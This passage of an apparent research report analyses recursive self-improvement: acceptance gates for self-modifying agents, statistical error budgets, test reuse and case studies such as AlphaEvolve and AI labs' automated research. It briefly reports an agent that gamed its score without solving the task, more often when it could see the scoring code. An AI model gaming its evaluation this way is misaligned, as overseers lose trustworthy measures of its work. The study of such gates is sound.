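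The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap of about seven points between the two final scores is roughly one standard error for a 50-task test, so it could be luck. Choosing the top scorer among many agents also favours those that scored well by luck.

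Some of the improvement carried over to tests that the search had not used. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent's score.

In a separate experiment, the goal was to stop the model from claiming to have used tools it had never called. Zhang and colleagues report that one agent optimised the score without solving the problem, and that this happened more often when agents could see the code that computed the score. The system also couldn't change its rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep.

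### Later systems

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter acceptance test in a system not directly descended from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system edits its own written instructions, skills and notes, while the model and the surrounding software stay fixed. After each edit, it reruns the tasks the edit should fix and a sample of tasks it already passed. It keeps the edit only if some failures disappear and no new ones appear.

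They tested it on Firm Knowledge, a benchmark of long-form questions from the legal AI company Harvey. The share of held-out tasks that the system passed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The gate can still miss damage because it checks only a sample of the earlier successes. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks that used to pass, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

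### The error budget

Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 useless changes, and the gate wrongly accepts each one with 1% probability. On average ten get through, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000.

The gate can avoid this by becoming stricter over time. If it allows the nth change an error rate of 0.01/n², the rates add up to

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.016

The chance of ever accepting a useless change is then at most 1.6%, no matter how many changes the proposer submits. *SGM* (2025), which describes a statistical version of the Gödel machine, points out that such schedules disprove the claim that any error rate above zero must eventually lead to failure.

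A lower error rate requires more tests. Suppose the gate runs the old and new programs on m fresh tasks. It scores each task +1 if only the new program succeeds, −1 if only the old one does and 0 otherwise. It accepts the change if the average exceeds d/2, where d is the smallest gain worth detecting. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent results, shows that a useless change passes with a probability of at most e^(−md²/8). Setting this equal to 0.01/n² gives

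m = (8/d²)(ln 100 + 2 ln n)

A change with a real gain of d is rejected with at most the same probability. The table uses a gain of 10 percentage points.

| Change | Permitted error rate | Fresh tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100 | 3,700 |
| 10th | 1 in 10,000 | 7,400 |
| 100th | 1 in a million | 11,100 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 100 million | 14,700 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 25,800 |

The number of tasks per change grows with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 3,700 tasks per change. Judging the first 1,000 changes takes about 13 million tasks, compared with 3.7 million at a constant 1%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so more precise tests would need fewer tasks. The size of the gain, d, affects the number of tasks much more than n does, because halving d quadruples every figure in the last column.

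If the gate uses 3,700 tasks for every change, it has to raise its threshold instead, from 5 points for the first change to 10 points for the thousandth. By then, a change with a real gain of 10 points passes only about half the time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report how often a gate accepts real improvements of a stated size, as well as how well it controls errors.

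### Reusing the same test

These figures assume fresh, independent tasks for every change. *PACE* (2026) notes that agents rarely have a steady supply of new labelled data, so the gate often reuses the same tasks.

Reusing a test lets information about it leak into later changes. Suppose a proposer knows nothing about the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It submits lists of random answers and learns only whether each list scored above 50%. About half do, and those lists average 51.3%. After 200 submissions, the proposer makes a new list from the majority answer to each question among the 100 or so successful lists. The new list scores about 60%, which random answers would achieve less than once in a billion attempts on a fresh test. The proposer would still score only about 50% on new questions.

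Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, explain that ordinary corrections for repeated testing do not cover this case, because they account for the number of tests but assume that nobody designed the candidates using earlier results from the same data. Their method, REUSE, shows the proposer only which change it accepted, if any, and divides the error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round.

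With one candidate per round and ten acceptances in the first 100 rounds, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sequences of acceptances and rejections. If the total error budget is 5%, the next change needs about four times as many tasks on a reused test as it would on a fresh one. Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of gates that compare a standardised score with a threshold. Before the first acceptance, the evidence required must grow roughly as ln(tK), where t is the number of rounds and K is the number of candidates per round. After P acceptances on a reused test, it must grow roughly as P ln(Kt/P), or the proposer can eventually get a useless change accepted.

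They also ran an experiment in which a language model tried to improve a program that classifies types of forest. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and the gate reused the same 2,000 test cases. The researchers counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases.

| Rule for accepting changes | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final real gain, in points |
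|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Search in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Test each candidate at a 5% error rate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Split a 5% error budget evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted under the first rule were false acceptances, yet its final result matched that of REUSE. The reused test overstated its total gain by only about 0.4 points. The false acceptances therefore did little harm here, but they could do more where a single bad change is dangerous. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which reusing benchmarks caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

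An earlier method, the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the proposer see scores but limits what they reveal. It keeps a development set that the proposer can inspect and a holdout set that it can't:

1. The proposer submits a candidate, and the method calculates its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the method returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
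3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added.
4. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the holdout set is retired once the budget runs out.

This method would defeat the random guesser. If both sets have 1,000 questions and the threshold is five points, the method returns only the development score for about 97% of the guesser's lists. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, but faster with the number of times the method has to reveal a holdout score.

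### A bound on gates that classify changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep accepting safe changes while its total risk stays limited. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The paper sets two conditions:

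- The sum of all δₙ must be finite, which limits the total risk.
- The sum of all TPRₙ must be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

The bound concerns gates that classify changes by measured features, when safe and unsafe changes can have the same features. For these gates,

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two groups are. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², for example, TPRₙ must also shrink so fast that its sum is finite, provided that the two groups overlap enough. The gate then accepts only finitely many safe changes on average. Scrivens notes that slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), can escape this theorem.

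The paper also gives a limit on how many safe changes a classifier can accept in a finite run. Suppose the measured feature follows a bell curve in each group, and the two curves lie one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps with a total error budget of 1, each δₙ is one in a million. The best possible classifier then accepts about 87 safe changes in total, while a verifier that accepts half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones accepts 500,000.

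The verifier in this comparison accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. For example, if a robot stays at least two metres from every obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most four metres, then any change smaller than half a unit is safe. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model, and counted a change as safe if it kept a measure of prediction error below twice its starting level. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted region were safe, but 92 of the 100 sampled outside it were safe too. The region's size was also based on an estimate rather than a proof.

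This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule based on measurements. The bound does not apply to it because its region contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap premise fails there. But accepting infinitely many safe changes does not guarantee endless improvement, since they could all stay within a small region around the original program. To move beyond that region, the system would have to verify a new starting point.

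### When the evidence per change can grow

The bound does not survive if the gate can collect more independent evidence about later changes. Suppose each observation of a change separates safe from unsafe by one standard deviation. Averaging m observations divides the noise by √m, so the separation becomes √m standard deviations. The best gate then accepts a safe change with probability

Φ(√m − z)

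where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and z is the threshold that an unsafe change exceeds with probability δₙ. For one in a million, z is about 4.75. With 23 observations, √m is about 4.80, so the gate accepts just over half of the safe changes and matches the verifier's 500,000.

In general, 2 ln(1/δₙ) observations are enough to accept at least half of the safe changes. If δₙ is 0.01/n², this is 9.2 + 4 ln n, or about 10 observations for the first change and 65 for the millionth. The total risk is at most about 1.6%, and the sum of TPRₙ is infinite, so both conditions hold. The proof for changing distributions assumes a fixed limit on how distinguishable safe and unsafe changes can become, but increasing the number of observations with n removes that limit.

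The gate needs more observations when each one is less informative. Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three physical systems. At a separation of 0.07, the gate would need about 1,900 observations for the first change and 13,000 for the millionth.

The observations also have to be new. Measuring the same feature of a program's code again adds no evidence, but running the program on another task can. The logarithm applies to gates that test each change directly. Scrivens calculates that a gate that instead learns a general rule from labelled examples needs a number of examples that grows as n⁴ to reach an error rate of 1/n².

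### Tasks that the test omits

All of these guarantees apply to the distribution the test tasks come from. Suppose a test covers 90% of what users ask for, and a change raises accuracy on those tasks by 2 points but lowers it on the other 10% by 30 points. Overall accuracy then falls by 1.2 points, and adding more test tasks of the same kind only makes the gate more likely to accept the change. The time-limited gate that Moser and colleagues describe failed in a similar way, because it never measured the tasks that the system could no longer do after each update.

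Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements carry over to other tasks by running a search mainly on Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than an agent from a search on all languages, but worse on the other languages. It still did much better on those languages than the initial agent. This is encouraging, but other programming languages are much closer to the tested tasks than, for example, security or honesty would be.

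A change can also alter the distribution after the gate accepts it. If a support program gets better at easy questions, users may start bringing it harder ones. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) includes a correction for such shifts, but does not prove that its combined method is safe when the agent chooses its own changes. The same problem arises when the gate itself is replaced. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their verifier tests depends on how well the answer pairs represent real errors.

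Regularly drawing new test tasks from actual use reduces the risk of leaving out a kind of task. If a kind of task makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing it. If it makes up one request in 100,000, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it, so rare but serious failures need tests designed for them.

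## The checks applied to four systems

A chess program that learns by self-play takes in very little from outside. A frontier laboratory (a company that develops the most capable AI models) constantly adds chips, data and user feedback. AlphaEvolve and A-Evolve-Training fall in between, because people set up the search and its scoring and then leave the software to look for improvements.

### A self-play game program

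AlphaZero was closed to data, and its task and hardware stayed the same throughout training. But the rules of chess scored its games, so theorems about learners with no correctness signal do not apply to it. Theorems about self-imitation don't apply either, because the network learned from a search that looked further ahead than the network could on its own.

Computing power is the limit a program is most likely to reach first. A stronger program needs more search or a better network, but no information beyond the rules. Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined a trillion per second would need more than 10²⁴ years to examine them all.

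In a small enough game, such as tic-tac-toe with its 5,478 positions, a system first reaches the limit set by the fixed task. Chess programs may be closer to perfect play than the number of positions suggests. AlphaZero drew most of its match games against Stockfish, and even a perfect player can't beat an opponent that makes no serious mistakes.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves programs for problems in which a computer can score the answer. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

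1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program. It can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them before the harder ones.
4. The program and its scores go into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps a variety of approaches.

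Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Its developer, Google DeepMind, reported two such results and is the source of the figures given here. The first is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Machines often run out of one resource, such as memory, while they still have spare processors. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. The second is a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made that operation 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

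The evaluators used external information. One replayed records of real workloads in a simulator, and the other measured running times on actual chips. Gemini generated the changes but did not evaluate them, so the limits on self-reward do not apply. The theorem about automatic gates does not apply either, because the evaluators only have to run finite tests.

The fixed task is the limit most likely to bind first, since each evaluator covers only one component. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this cut total training time by 1%, the operation accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

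*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, calls this kind of pattern a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the parts it has not improved dominate. The paper also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, ordinary algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed by 1% about every three days.

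AlphaEvolve could keep contributing if people gave it one component after another, but they would have to choose each component and write its evaluator. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that the gains from this feedback were moderate and that each cycle took months.

### A-Evolve-Training

AlphaEvolve works best when it can test many candidates quickly. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used AI agents for a much slower search, looking for better ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters. They entered their system in a public contest run by NVIDIA. All contestants started with the same Nemotron model and tried to make it better at logic puzzles, such as working out the hidden rule that transforms a string of binary digits.

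Each of the four rounds followed the same procedure:

1. Eight coding agents each received a copy of training code that people had checked. One ran it unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
2. The agents ran the training jobs, fixed errors and tested the resulting models.
3. Another agent summarised the results and fetched scores from the contest's public leaderboard.
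4. A further agent rewrote the search instructions for the next round, including the best settings so far and a list of ideas to avoid.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On 1 June 2026, the top human entry had a score of 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries.

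The internal score stopped being a good guide to the leaderboard score in round 3. The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, and raised its accuracy on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they then gave these puzzles less weight in training, the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. These results suggested that equation puzzles were not holding back the leaderboard score. For round 4, the agents were therefore told to try changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle.

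Shi and colleagues regard this as evidence that an autonomous system can revise the rules of its own search. But people had given the agent that wrote the instructions a set of higher rules that it could not edit. These required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and any gap between the two scores as a warning. The internal score alone would have favored keeping the round 3 recipe.

The gap of 0.01 from the top human entry is too small to mean much. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* mentions a contestant's warning that repeated submissions can differ by a few points. The final ranking used a private leaderboard, on which one contestant fell from second place to sixth. The agents consulted the public leaderboard in every round, so they may have fitted their choices partly to that test. Shi and colleagues ran the experiment only once. They also used the system on models with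 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

The experiment automated one stage of building a better model, but it was not a full cycle of recursive self-improvement. The newly trained models did not replace the coding agents, and every round started from the same base model.

The number of reliable training runs is the limit most likely to be reached first. By round 2, random variation between runs already made small gains in the internal score untrustworthy. Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe have leaderboard scores with a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting a real gain of 0.01 between two recipes, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, then takes about 16 runs of each. That total of 32 runs equals the number of agents launched in all four rounds. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the comparison would take about 125 runs in total.

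### AI research inside the laboratories

Nearly all the evidence about automated research at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures patchy and voluntary. The main figures from 2026 are all self-reported:

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude, May | Over 80% |
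| Anthropic | Merged code per contributor per day, second quarter, compared with 2021–2024 | About 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention, over six months | Over half |

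The first two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues also cite its comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

The 26% figure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction, and none was at AL5.

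Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Neither set of figures is therefore an independent measurement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

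OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

A laboratory is open in every respect. It gets new data from experiments, users and companies that sell training data. Software tests, human reviewers and customers provide feedback, and researchers choose new tasks. Hardware grows too, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power increases about 3.3-fold per year. Theorems about isolated learners therefore don't apply to the laboratory as a whole, even if it trains some models only on their own output.

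### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

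Both claims could be true, because research also depends on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, doubling researchers' output raises total research effort by only 26%, and doubling total effort would take an eightfold increase in their output.

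METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. They estimate the strength of this loop in three steps:

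1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points.
3. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. Each point must therefore add about 15%.

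Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%. They think the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

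They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but the result depends heavily on the first step. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold per year. At that rate, if research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The 9% estimate is also an average since early 2025, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

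A faster loop might also improve only some abilities. AI could become much better at raising scores on easily checked tasks, such as coding, while making slower progress on work that has no quick test. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

### What limits the laboratories now

Human review and direction seem to be the first limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, people's capacity to review it has become the constraint. OpenAI's figures on human intervention suggest a similar limit. Both companies' evidence is self-reported. The limit could ease if agents became better at reviewing code and choosing what to work on.

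Computing power for experiments is likely to be the next bottleneck. OpenAI calls it a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of what was freed. This suggests that researchers had more experiments planned than the available chips could run.

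Experiments may also use far more computing power than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Epoch AI counted all other training as experiments, though, so its figure and Whitfill and Wu's may not measure the same thing.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further has no effect until compute grows.

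### Which premises hold

None of the four systems has to solve every problem in a hard class exactly, do equally well on all definable problems, or judge every possible program by its unlimited behaviour. The systems differ more clearly on the remaining premises.

| Premise | Self-play chess program | AlphaEvolve | A-Evolve-Training | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside data arrive after the start | Holds | Fails: the evaluator measures real running times | Fails: leaderboard scores arrive each round | Fails |
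| No outside signal of correctness | Fails: the rules decide who won | Fails: the evaluator scores each program | Fails: the contest scores each entry | Fails: tests, experiments and users provide feedback |
| The successor only copies its predecessor's output | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails for the laboratory as a whole |
| Hardware stays fixed | Holds during a run | Holds during a run | Roughly holds during the contest | Fails over months, but roughly holds over days |
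| The task never changes | Holds | Holds for each evaluator | Holds | Fails |
| Useful trials are slow or noisy | Fails: games are fast and exactly scored | Fails for quick tests | Holds | Holds for large experiments |
| Many changes face the same test | Fails: each game is new | Holds | Holds | Holds for fixed benchmarks |
| **Limit most likely to bind first** | Computing power | The small share of the total that one component can save | The number of reliable training runs | Human review and direction, then computing power for experiments |
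| **Main evidence** | Published match and training results | Google's own figures | One run by its developers, with a public leaderboard score | The companies' own figures |
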